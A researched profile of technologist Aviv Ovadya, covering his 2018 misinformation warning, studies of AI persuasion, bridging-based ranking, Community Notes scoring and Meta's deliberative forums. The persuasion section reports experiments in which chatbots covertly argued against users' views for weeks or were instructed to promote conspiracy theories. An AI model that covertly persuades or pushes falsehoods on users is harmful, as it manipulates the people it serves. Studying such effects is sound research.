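# Aviv Ovadya: from warnings about misinformation to democratic governance of AI

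## The 2018 "infocalypse" warning and how it has held up

Aviv Ovadya is a technologist who works on the effects of online platforms and artificial intelligence on democratic societies. He became widely known in February 2018 for warning of an "infocalypse", a catastrophic failure of the information environment in which people believe falsehoods or stop believing anything. He later proposed that platforms favour content that wins approval from people who usually disagree, and that members of the public chosen by lottery decide platform policy. More recently he has worked on democratic processes for governing AI. Ovadya took a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and wrote software for companies including Quora and Google, according to his Tow Center biography. In 2016 he left the industry to work full time on what technology does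 to society. His main posts since then are these:

- By February 2018: chief technologist of the Center for Social Media Responsibility at the University of Michigan, and fellow at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism
- By 2019: the Thoughtful Technology Project, which he founded
- 2021–22: fellow in the Technology and Public Purpose Project at Harvard's Belfer Center
- By December 2022: affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center
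- By October 2023: research fellow at newDemocracy, affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI and a founder of the AI & Democracy Foundation, as the Journal of Democracy listed him
- 2026: chief executive of the AI & Democracy Foundation, the operating name of the non-profit Thoughtful Tech Project Inc

Ovadya's papers on platform ranking and platform policy came out of Harvard's Belfer Center before he became affiliated with Berkman Klein, a separate Harvard centre.

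### The argument

A few weeks before the 2016 US presidential election, Ovadya gave a talk titled "Infocalypse" to technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Employees of the big platforms largely ignored it, according to Charlie Warzel's BuzzFeed News profile *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis* (2018), which brought the warning to a wide public. Ovadya made the case himself in a 2018 essay for The WorldPost, a partnership of the Berggruen Institute and The Washington Post. The printed version, *What's Worse Than Fake News?* (2018), uses the spelling "infopocalypse".

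Ovadya's argument begins with advertising revenue, which platforms such as Facebook and Twitter earn by attracting users' attention. They therefore rank content by how likely users are to click, share, comment or keep watching, regardless of whether it is true. This practice is known as engagement-based ranking. A writer can make a false story as shocking as he likes, while a reporter has to keep to what happened, so the false story will often rank higher. Ovadya wrote that misinformation, sensationalism and divisiveness drew the attention and the money, whether the publisher was a Russian troll, a monk in Myanmar preaching ethnic cleansing or an established newspaper. He told Warzel that no real checks would stop somebody who set out to exploit this.

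AI was already central to the warning in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Hobbyists were using open-source software to put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos, and researchers at the University of Washington had turned audio clips into lip-synced video of the speaker. Skilled people had always been able to forge things, but Ovadya was alarmed that anyone might become able to do it by pressing a button, and that the ranking systems would then spread the forgeries to millions.

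Ovadya worried about disbelief as much as false belief. His essay opens by asking which does more harm, "no one believing anything, or everyone believing lies". He argued that representative government requires accountability, which in turn requires citizens who can tell the trustworthy from the dishonest. Easy forgery leads some voters to believe forgeries and others to dismiss every recording as a possible fake, and neither group can hold an official to account.

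Ovadya described several scenarios to Warzel. In "automated laser phishing", software scans what people post online and writes messages that convincingly imitate their friends. People can easily ignore existing spam because it looks like spam, but Ovadya said they would give up on their inboxes if all of it looked like email from someone they knew. In "reality apathy", people facing constant misinformation stop paying attention to news, and the public is no longer informed enough to sustain democracy. In "polity simulation", bots pose as constituents and flood legislators' switchboards and inboxes with believable pleas. In "diplomacy manipulation", a forged clip of a leader declaring war provokes a hasty retaliation, even if the forgery is imperfect.

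Ovadya regarded laser phishing as inevitable but called a cross-border market in people whom buyers can manipulate ("human puppets") far-fetched. His projection spanned two decades, so an assessment in 2026 covers less than half of it.

### Reception, and the claim to have predicted 2016

Press coverage of Ovadya was generous. Metro US's *The man who predicted the fake news crisis* said flatly that he had been right, and the Brunswick Review introduced him as the "prophet" of the infocalypse. Two years after the profile, BuzzFeed News ran a follow-up, *The Information Apocalypse Is Already Here, And Reality Is Losing* (2020).

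Measurements from the period suggest a more modest problem. Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow's *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (2017) combined audience data, fact-checkers' archives and a survey. Known false stories favouring Donald Trump drew 30 million Facebook shares in the three months before the vote, against eight million for those favouring Hillary Clinton. Yet the average American saw and remembered about one such story, and only 14 percent called social media their most important source of election news. Ovadya had correctly identified a weakness that the platforms were ignoring, but it is much less clear that it was a crisis on the scale the headlines implied.

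According to *Trends in the Diffusion of Misinformation on Social Media* (2018), interactions with 570 known producers of false stories rose on both Facebook and Twitter until the end of 2016, then fell sharply on Facebook but kept rising on Twitter. When Ovadya told Warzel in January 2018, "We're even more screwed now", these interactions had been falling on Facebook for about a year. He was fairer in his essay, where he granted that Facebook and its peers had begun to take misinformation seriously, and moved his concern to forgery.

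### The remedies he favoured then

Ovadya's essay called for industry, government and civil society to invest heavily in four things. The first was continuous monitoring of how much popular content was false, which he worked on at Michigan, where he led the development of a platform metric called the Iffy Quotient. The second was boards to review the social consequences of AI research and platform design, like the ethics boards that vet medical studies. The third was technical systems to verify that a camera had recorded a video at a given time and place. The fourth was getting platforms to stop rewarding sensational content, perhaps by changing how a post's popularity affects its prominence in the news feed. He doubted that labeling forgeries would be enough, because people do not form beliefs by reading labels.

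The idea about research grew into *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), a paper Ovadya wrote with Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge. They asked how researchers should publish work on synthetic media (images, audio, video and text that software generates or alters) when others could use it to cause harm. They noted that such research can help wrongdoers by producing a finished tool that anyone can run, by supplying code, data or models to people with some skill, or just by drawing attention to a possibility that criminals had not considered. The remedies can conflict. Keeping quiet about voice cloning avoids giving scammers the idea, but public alarm may push telephone companies to make caller numbers harder to fake. Ovadya's own publicity in 2018 also risked giving wrongdoers ideas.

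Ovadya and Whittlestone also traced how a laboratory result comes to be regularly abused. Wrongdoers must learn of the capability, be able to deploy it, and find it profitable. Once a tool is easy to use and profitable, withdrawing it is almost impossible, which they called an "access ratchet". In a "disinformation ratchet", a group wins political power through disinformation, then uses that power to control the media and weaken its opponents' defences. Slowing the spread of tools might allow time to strengthen those defences.

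The paper sets out several release policies and explicitly declines to argue for any one of them. A laboratory can publish a paper without the trained model, release weaker versions first, wait until somebody else replicates the result, or give access only to applicants it has vetted. The paper also lists reasons why these restrictions might fail. Two harmless papers can combine into something dangerous, and a rival laboratory can publish what others withhold. Restriction also leaves a few research groups with disproportionate control over the technology. The paper recommends a shared vocabulary, regular workshops and paid outside experts to assess risk. These measures all leave the decisions with researchers and specialists. In the same year Ovadya discovered representative deliberation, in which people chosen by lottery study an issue and reach recommendations, and his later proposals moved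 towards it.

### Fabricated media

Ovadya's prediction that forgery would become easy soon came true. By mid-2019, as he and Whittlestone noted, people were using face-swapping tools to harass journalists and synthetic voices to steal money. In January 2024, New Hampshire's justice department was investigating robocalls in which an apparently AI-generated voice of President Biden told voters to skip the primary. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies digital forgery, said in a Washington Post article that making such material no longer required computing skills.

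A separate dispute was whether forgeries would change what the public believes. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that people who want false stories already find enough of them, so extra supply changes little, and that crude fakes had always worked well enough. The 2024 elections seemed to support their argument. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought most of the rest could have been made cheaply without AI.

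That count describes the tools and habits of 2024. Since then, the UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) has pointed to reports of state-linked groups using AI to build false identities and get hired by Western companies, and of influence operations producing content in many languages. These cases resemble what Ovadya described, especially the impersonation, though none involved a forged clip pushing a government into retaliation. Reports of use also do not establish how well the operations worked.

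### Automated persuasion

Ovadya's scenarios depended on imitation and volume, such as a fake friend or ten thousand fake constituents. Most later research tests whether a chatbot can argue people out of their opinions. That is a different question, but it is still relevant to his warning because a false persona is of little use if it cannot persuade people.

There is now strong evidence that AI can persuade people. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Kobi Hackenburg, Caroline Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text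 with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. In a further experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

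The advantage came largely from speed. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and pace, it no longer had a lead over debaters who had since received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were inaccurate. This is close to the flood Ovadya feared, but with arguments instead of forged messages from friends. Tailoring, which laser phishing depends on, seems to matter less for opinions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites a large British study in which personalised arguments added little.

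This kind of persuasion also works for falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Thomas Costello, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. But instructing them to use only accurate information sharply weakened their case for the conspiracy, one model almost entirely refused to argue for it, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief. Safeguards made a real difference in this study, a possibility the bleaker parts of the 2018 warning did not allow for.

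Two findings count against the idea that AI can steer the public at will. First, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an initial AI effect on attitudes of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 five to ten months later, and that the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Second, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use rather than in a survey. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions: a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, an unmodified chatbot, or an unmodified chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no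 policy question. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Most people do not spend their time discussing economic policy with a chatbot, and persuasion has little effect without an audience. Simon likewise thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for large effects outside experiments and found no evidence of any. The difficulty of getting attention is the best reason to think the 2018 warning overstated the danger to public opinion. It applies less to the scenarios about impersonation, because a message that seems to come from a friend already has the reader's attention, and bots writing to a legislator need to reach only one office.

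### General distrust

Politicians did learn to call genuine evidence fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the benefit of doing so the "liar's dividend", a term that Brookings applies to officials trying to survive a scandal. Trump claimed that an advertisement showing his gaffes was AI-generated, although many people had watched the events live. A politician in Tamil Nadu made the same claim about a leaked recording in which he appeared to accuse his own party of corruption, and experts could not settle whether it was real.

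Reality apathy is a stronger claim, that whole populations will give up on the news, and these episodes do not establish it. If anything, the experiments suggest that people trust too much. In the study by Costello and colleagues, participants who heard arguments for a conspiracy rated the model as more informative than did participants who heard arguments against it, and they reported greater trust in AI afterwards. At least in the short run, people talking with a fluent machine seem more ready to believe it than to doubt everything.

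In the same January 2024 article, Ovadya said the public knew far more about deepfakes than it had five years earlier. But he warned that each politician who escaped blame by claiming evidence was fake would encourage others to do the same, a "contagion effect" that he compared to the spread of false claims about rigged elections. He said technology companies could watermark AI-made audio or adopt common standards for recording where media come from, but he put most weight on changing the algorithms that promote sensational content. He told the Post that as long as platforms reward sensation and conflict, that is what will surface, "whether deepfake or not".

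## Ranking content by agreement across divides

In 2018 Ovadya asked platforms to stop rewarding sensational posts, but he said little about what they should reward instead. In a February 2022 Belfer Center blog post, *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?*, he proposed that they favour content that wins approval from people who usually disagree. He expanded the post that May into a report, *Bridging-Based Ranking*. This work overlapped with his proposal for lottery-selected assemblies to set platform policy, which he had published as a paper in October 2021. Ovadya wrote that much of his motivation for the assemblies paper came from the problem of who could legitimately decide on ranking.

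### Changing the reward

In 2018 Ovadya argued that engagement-based ranking favours sensational content. His later case for bridging focuses on the people who make that content. Attention brings money, status and power, so a system that allocates attention also influences what politicians, journalists and entertainers produce. People have good evolutionary reasons to listen when someone says an enemy is threatening their family, which gives anyone who wants an audience a reason to post such claims.

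Deleting the worst posts leaves this incentive in place. Ovadya expected that if hostility stopped earning attention, people would post much less of it and moderators would have less to delete. Reordering also keeps every post online, though for a writer whose posts rank last in everyone's feed, the effect may be close to deletion. Ovadya's answer to this objection was that no ranking is neutral. A chronological feed, which many reformers wanted, favours whoever posts most. He was also unconvinced by "middleware", a proposal from Francis Fukuyama and colleagues to let outside companies rank content on users' behalf. He admitted that he would enjoy that control, but users could choose feeds that flattered their own side, and politicians would still have an incentive to supply them.

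He acknowledged that researchers disagreed about how much ranking causes division, partly because they had little access to platform data. He also accepted that bridging might reduce a platform's engagement somewhat in the short run. He weighed this against a better reputation with advertisers, less pressure from regulators and lower moderation costs, at a time when Meta was paying one moderation contractor more than $500 million a year.

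### A worked example

Suppose that 100 people rate two posts. Eighty of them belong to group X and twenty to group Y.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in X (80 people) | 72 (90%) | 48 (60%) |
| Approvals in Y (20 people) | 2 (10%) | 12 (60%) |
| Total approvals | 74 | 60 |
| Lower of the two groups' rates | 10% | 60% |

Post A wins on total approvals because X is so large. Post B wins if the platform scores each post by the lower of the two groups' approval rates. Under that rule, neither group can push a post to the top alone. A real engagement-based system predicts what each user will respond to, rather than simply counting approvals. It would probably show A to members of X and an equivalent favourite to members of Y, leaving the two groups with less and less in common to talk about.

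A bridging signal measures how well content does across a divide, so the platform first needs to identify the divides. Ovadya thought it could infer them from patterns of likes and shares without analysing the content, which would help in languages that software handled badly. He proposed promoting posts like Post B, which is already popular with both groups, rather than pushing the other side's posts at people, which one experiment he cited had found can increase polarisation.

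### How Community Notes scores a note

X, formerly Twitter, runs the best-known working example. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. The system began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first a note needed "helpful" ratings from 84 percent of its raters, so a large enough bloc could publish what it liked. On 28 February 2022 the company dropped that rule, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. Its replacement was a model that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues describe in *Birdwatch* (2022):

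predicted rating = global mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The global mean reflects how generous raters are overall, and the rater intercept reflects how generous the individual rater is. The two factors represent viewpoint, and the software estimates them from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. The product of a rater's factor and a note's factor raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. The note intercept is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain.

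A high note intercept signals approval across viewpoints, as an example with two raters shows. Their factors are +1 and −1, their intercepts are zero, and the global mean is 0.5. If only the first finds a note helpful, a note factor of 0.5 accounts for both ratings exactly (0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0), and the note intercept stays at zero. If both find it helpful, the note intercept must be 0.5, because any note factor that raises one prediction lowers the other. When only raters from one side have rated a note, either the note intercept or the note factor could explain their approval. The model penalises large intercepts more heavily than large factors, so it attributes most one-sided support to viewpoint.

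X displays a note once its intercept reaches 0.40, according to Bertani and colleagues. The company has kept the same basic model. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes these terms in the official code as of May 2026. The score determines only whether a note appears under a post. When Thorburn and Ovadya wrote about bridging for Nieman Lab in October 2023, Facebook and X had both used its core logic, but neither had used it in the main feed.

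### What Ovadya added

Ovadya named the technique "bridging-based ranking" and made the general argument that platforms should apply it to whatever they rank, but he did not invent it. Polis, an open-source consultation tool that has informed policy in Taiwan, groups participants by how they vote on one another's comments and promotes comments that do well in every group. Birdwatch was already running, and Ovadya cited it as an early example alongside apparent experiments with comment ranking at Facebook. Twitter's researchers adopted his term, which Wojcik and colleagues write appeared while they were developing and releasing their algorithm. They also mention an earlier leaderboard of Twitter users whose posts both Democrats and Republicans liked.

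He then developed a research agenda with Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) treats social media feeds, consultation tools like Polis and meetings with human facilitators as systems that allocate people's limited attention. Such a system is bridging if it increases "mutual understanding and trust across divides". To build one, a designer needs a model of how groups in a population relate to each other, signals that content is helping or harming those relations, and metrics to track the result. The paper lists open problems at each step. It also presents its diagram of the possible benefits to society as speculative, which was fair because almost nobody had tested bridging on a feed.

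### What Community Notes has achieved

Notes slow the spread of the posts they appear on. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes at X, cite two outside estimates in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One study found that reposts dropped by 46 percent after a note appeared. Another found that spread fell by an average of 62 percent and that the odds of the author deleting the post roughly doubled. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

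Most notes never reach the public, however. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, examined 1.6 million notes from the first four years. Only 8.3 percent reached Helpful status, while 87.7 percent stayed at "Needs More Ratings". Of the posts with a proposed note, 13.55 percent got a Helpful one. Donald Trump's post of his mugshot in August 2023 attracted 90 notes, and none of them qualified. Successful notes took 26 hours on average to appear, whereas half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours. The reductions in spread are therefore a poor guide to the notes' effect on misleading posts as a whole.

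Those counts stop in January 2025. That September, X began allowing AI systems to propose notes, while leaving the rating to people. By June 2026, Miller and colleagues report, one AI writer built by X's team was producing 52 percent of the notes that became Helpful, and the daily number of Helpful notes has risen by 86 percent since the change. On 42 percent of the posts with a Helpful note, no human had proposed a note. AI has eased the shortage of writers, but agreement among raters is still scarce. Even among human-written notes that attract enough ratings, only about one in ten becomes Helpful.

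### Experiments on whole feeds

The closest test of Ovadya's proposal is a field experiment by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, whose authors include Thorburn. They recruited American users of Facebook, Reddit and X to install a browser extension that could alter their feeds for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned the 9,386 people in the analysis to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, two of which relied mainly on bridging. "Uprank Bridging" promoted posts and comments that software judged compassionate, curious or well reasoned. "Diverse Approval" replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable. Diverse Approval is the closest to Ovadya's definition of bridging, though it used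 predicted approval, whereas Community Notes uses real ratings.

Across all five alternatives, affective polarisation (how much people prefer their own party's supporters to the other's) fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Neither Uprank Bridging nor Diverse Approval had a statistically significant effect alone. Only two alternatives did, a version of Uprank Bridging that also demoted toxic posts (0.042 standard deviations) and one that inserted news from reputable outlets (0.044). All five estimates were in the direction of less polarisation, and with about 1,400 people in each group the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but the results give no good reason to prefer bridging to plain news.

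The commercial results were also mixed. On average, participants with altered feeds spent more time on X and less on Facebook and Reddit. But those with the Diverse Approval feed spent significantly less time on X, which would worry platform managers. Participants across the altered feeds also reported slightly worse experiences.

Even a small effect looks respectable compared with the results of earlier experiments. Stray and colleagues recount that chronological feeds, fewer reshares and fewer like-minded sources did not change polarisation in tests on Facebook and Instagram. Piccardi and colleagues reduced it on X by 2.1 points in ten days by demoting polarising posts. The failure of chronological feeds to reduce polarisation supports Ovadya's low opinion of them, but it also weakens his premise that engagement-based ranking is a major cause of division.

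None of these experiments could test his main argument, which concerns the people who produce content, because a politician will not change tone when only a few thousand users have installed an extension. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform switched, which is plausible but unproven. The best available evidence on incentives comes from the change to Community Notes in 2022, when a banner told contributors that majority rule had ended. Bertani and colleagues compared the months before and after, and found that a score for how neatly contributors' ratings divided them into two hostile camps fell from 0.740 to 0.649. The share of negative interactions rose from 0.320 to 0.390, so people quarrelled more but less along party lines. The pattern held among contributors active in both periods. However, there was no control group, and other things on the platform also changed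 in those months.

Platforms could run the missing experiments themselves. Ovadya contributed to *Better Feeds*, a March 2025 report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute that urged platforms to test design changes over long periods and to rank content by what users value in the long term.

### Objections and replies

Two groups that disagree about everything else can still share a false belief, and a bridging score will not detect it. Wojcik and colleagues recognised this risk and responded with survey experiments, in which the notes their model selected improved people's understanding of misleading posts. Researchers who later checked notes about COVID-19 vaccines found 97 percent of them entirely accurate. The more common failure with notes seems to be that accurate ones are not shown. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report that users never saw 74 percent of the accurate notes about the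 2024 US election. Feeds are a harder case, because a like is not a judgement about accuracy. Ovadya also noticed that frivolous content might score very well on bridging, and suggested that platforms may need to promote essential public information separately.

Bridging makes some kinds of manipulation harder, because a partisan bloc can no longer publish a note by sheer numbers and needs approval from raters who usually oppose it. Blocking a note is easier. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner asked them to rate a note "not helpful". The note had won Helpful status within about three hours and lost it after about a day, though this does not prove the appeal worked. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals on this channel and another. In simulations that Mohammadi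 and colleagues discuss, a small fraction of bad raters could keep helpful notes from ever appearing.

Austin Clyde, then a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, attacked an early version of the proposal in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* (2022). He objected on political grounds to prioritizing content that narrows algorithmically inferred divisions. Campaigners for an unpopular cause have the most to lose, since their posts will score badly until they have won over some of their opponents. Ovadya conceded that heavy-handed bridging might hamper necessary activism, and called for research on how to tell constructive from destructive conflict. Ovadya and Thorburn likewise insist that they do not want to eliminate conflict or make everyone believe the same things. That states an aim but does not provide a method for achieving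 it. Bridging can protect a minority, as in the worked example, where Y's twenty members count for as much as X's eighty, but it does not protect a minority scattered evenly across both groups.

The definition of bridging is still unsettled. In February 2026 Blair, de Raaij and colleagues pointed out in *The Structure of Bridging* that nobody had defined it with full rigour and that existing tools measure different things. Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates together, while Remesh, a similar tool that the United Nations has used in Libya, takes the lowest rate. If the worked example also included a post C, approved by 40 members of X (50%) and 16 members of Y (80%), Remesh's rule would rank B above C, by 60% to 50%, but Polis's rule would rank C above B, by 0.40 to 0.36.

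Blair and colleagues object mainly to dividing the population one way in advance, since people who split one way on immigration may split another way on housing. To score a comment, they propose dividing participants by whether they approved each of the other comments, scoring the comment across each split, and averaging the results. One of their measures gives a comment a high score when the people who approve it disagree about most other things. In their tests, these measures were much more robust than Polis's when many votes were missing, as is usually the case. The choice between measures also depends on what kind of agreement a platform should reward, and Ovadya wanted representative groups of users to decide that.

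## Lottery-selected assemblies for platform policy, and Meta's trials

In the spring of 2019, nearly three years before he proposed bridging-based ranking, Ovadya was advising Facebook (now Meta) on its policy for manipulated media. He had been stuck on who should make decisions about technologies that cross borders. National governments answer only to their own citizens, and a company's policy staff don't answer to any public, even if they consult many outside experts. At about the same time, he learned of representative deliberation, which offered a possible answer. He described this in a July 2023 essay for WIRED, *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI*.

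### How a citizens' assembly works

The best-known form of representative deliberation is the citizens' assembly, which a government usually convenes. Organisers choose the members by sortition, a lottery that gives the group roughly the same demographic make-up as the population. They pay members for their time and ideally help with childcare, travel and internet access, so that people who couldn't otherwise afford to come can take part.

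Members then spend one to three weekends in a learning phase, where they hear from experts and interested parties and get to know one another in small groups with trained facilitators. In the deliberation phase, which takes at least another weekend, they work through possible proposals and reach decisions, usually by voting. The public can watch the hearings, but the small-group discussions are private.

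South Korea had used such methods on nuclear power, Ireland on abortion, and France on climate policy after the Yellow Vest protests. Ovadya took these cases as evidence that ordinary people can handle complicated, bitterly contested subjects if they have time and help. He also quoted a 2019 article in Science by John Dryzek and colleagues, who wrote that deliberation can overcome polarisation even in groups of like-minded partisans. It is less clear whether the wider public will accept a decision that an assembly makes alone. Ireland's assembly only made a recommendation, and voters settled the matter in a 2018 referendum.

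### An assembly on Facebook's political ads

Ovadya applied the method to companies in the Belfer Center's *Towards Platform Democracy*, a working paper of October 2021 that grew out of a two-page memo he had circulated privately since the previous autumn. "Platform democracy" is his name for setting platforms' policies through democratic processes, and a "platform assembly" is a citizens' assembly that decides one such policy. His main example concerns political advertising on Facebook in the United States:

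1. Mark Zuckerberg gives a fixed sum to an independent organisation that runs assemblies, and sets the question: which political ads should Facebook allow, and with what targeting?
2. Before anyone meets, he commits Facebook to adopt every proposal that wins over 70 percent of the assembly's vote, to explain in detail why it rejects any proposal that wins over 50 percent, or both.
3. The organisers invite politicians, campaigners, academics, Facebook's own staff and others to argue for the policies they prefer.
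4. Every American user, and possibly non-users whom the policy affects, can enter a lottery for about 100 seats.
5. The members learn and deliberate. They can call further experts and rewrite proposals, and they finish by voting on each one.
6. Facebook adopts or answers the proposals as it promised.

If Zuckerberg made both promises, a proposal with 74 votes out of 100 would become policy, and Facebook would have to either adopt one with 58 or explain itself in public. Ovadya thought the whole process could take less than three months. He suggested starting in one country with one main language and moving to global assemblies later.

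A chief executive might agree to this because any decision about political ads will anger some party, and executives often do not want the responsibility. Elected politicians have a conflict of interest because the rules affect their own campaigns, and constitutions often limit what governments may do about speech. Ovadya was less convincing on what happens when an assembly's decision conflicts with a law. He wrote that the platform could challenge the law, obey it or ignore it, much as platforms already do. That may be attractive when the law comes from a dictatorship, but it is hard to see why 100 people in a company's assembly should overrule an elected parliament.

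Facebook had already tried letting all its users vote on its rules. The votes, which began in 2009, would bind the company only if 30 percent of users took part. The first attracted less than 1 percent, Paul Gowder of Northwestern University writes in *Platform Democracy Now!* (2023). In 2012 Facebook asked users whether to abolish the votes. About 650,000 people responded, according to Tech Policy Press, and 88 percent wanted to keep the system, but the result would have counted only if more than 300 million had taken part. One columnist had estimated that it would take an hour to understand the first ballot. A voter among hundreds of millions has little reason to spend that hour. Members of a 100-seat assembly have more reason to study the question, because they are paid to do so and might well change the outcome.

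Meta also had the Oversight Board, which Facebook founded in 2020 to review its decisions about individual posts. Facebook chose the first members, and members have included human rights lawyers, journalists and a former prime minister. Meta has pledged to follow the board's rulings on particular posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can disregard its policy recommendations. Ovadya valued the board's independence and thought its members took the job seriously, but he called it "an elite body". In a platform assembly, experts would still give advice, but people who live with the policy would decide. He thought this mattered more for writing general rules than for judging single cases, and suggested that a body like the board could pick the issues for assemblies to consider.

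### Meta's Community Forums

In June 2022 Ovadya told the technology journalist Casey Newton that several major platforms were evaluating platform assemblies, but would not name them. Meta had just finished a trial, which Newton revealed that September in Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance*. Ovadya had been promoting the idea, but he wrote in WIRED that Meta began its pilot independently. He then advised the company and observed its next forum, without pay.

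Meta calls these exercises Community Forums. Its own list, which Meta updated in June 2026, contains six:

| Date | Subject | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2022 | Misleading climate posts | 257 | 5 |
| December 2022 | Bullying and harassment in the metaverse | 6,488 | 32 |
| October 2023 | Principles for AI chatbots | 1,545 | 4 |
| October 2024 | Personalised AI agents | 887 | 5 |
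| November 2025 | Uses of AI agents, with five other companies | 503 | 2 |
| November 2025 | Wearable devices | 550 | 2 |

The climate pilot was the closest to a citizens' assembly. Meta hired a consultancy, the Behavioural Insights Team, to run three online assemblies on posts that might mislead people about climate change but contained no claim that a fact-checker could disprove. After three days of briefings and discussion, participants voted on whether Meta should inform users (for example with a warning label), reduce the posts' spread, prohibit them or do nothing. All three assemblies put informing users first. Participants generally opposed reducing the posts' spread because they thought it would stifle discussion.

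The consultants acknowledged they had not told participants how well each option was likely to work, and that some people struggled to distinguish misleading posts from false ones. The vote is therefore a better guide to what participants considered fair than to what would reduce confusion about the climate. Meta initially refused to tell Newton what the groups had decided, but the consultants later published the result.

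For the metaverse forum, Meta worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and used deliberative polling, a method that the lab's director, James Fishkin, developed in the late 1980s. Participants answer a questionnaire, learn about the subject and discuss it, then answer the questionnaire again so that researchers can measure how opinions shift. They don't have to draft a proposal or reach agreement. The forum covered 56 ready-made proposals, mostly about how far a platform should police members-only spaces in virtual reality. Participants met online for a weekend, and a control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without deliberating. Ovadya and Connected by Data (2023), a group that studies public participation in data governance, counted 19 languages at the forum, while the Stanford lab counted 23.

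According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll*, support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59 to 71 percent. Support for making the creators of spaces with repeated bullying take a moderation course rose from 67 to 78 percent. Participants were more reluctant to punish, with only 43 percent wanting platforms to remove such spaces and 45 percent wanting to ban their creators from opening new members-only ones. Scores on nine factual questions improved by about ten percentage points.

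Afterwards, 82 percent of participants said they would recommend the format to Meta for future decisions. This is encouraging, but they had all agreed to give up a weekend for it, so the figure doesn't show whether users who stayed at home would accept a rule made this way. Ovadya's argument for assemblies depends on that acceptance. Few of those users are likely to have heard of the forum, since he wrote that Meta had "quietly announced" its results.

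A reporter from Democracy Technologies watched part of the October 2023 forum on AI chatbots. Participants received a 50-page briefing and attended two sessions of about three hours each, which combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of six experts. Software ran the small groups without a human moderator and gave each speaker 45 seconds. Many people did not realise they could finish early, so a lot of time passed in silence. Some participants kept their cameras off and contributed nothing while the reporter was watching. Others had real discussions, including one about whether users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots.

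Jennifer Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, published the results in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024). Majorities thought chatbots should be able to behave like humans and use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew. Opinions on some questions moved by as much as 20.5 percent.

Ovadya had already criticised the metaverse forum because participants had little agency, the deliberation was thin, and Meta had not explained what it would do as a result. His own design gives members at least two weekends and lets them rewrite the proposals, whereas the forum's participants spent one weekend responding to a fixed list. The AI forum repeated these faults. Meta's staff and the Stanford team chose the topics, and Meta did not agree in advance to any specific response.

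### What Meta did with the results

Meta's promises have been modest. It announced the AI forum in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023), saying that the principles participants favoured "could then help inform our systems".

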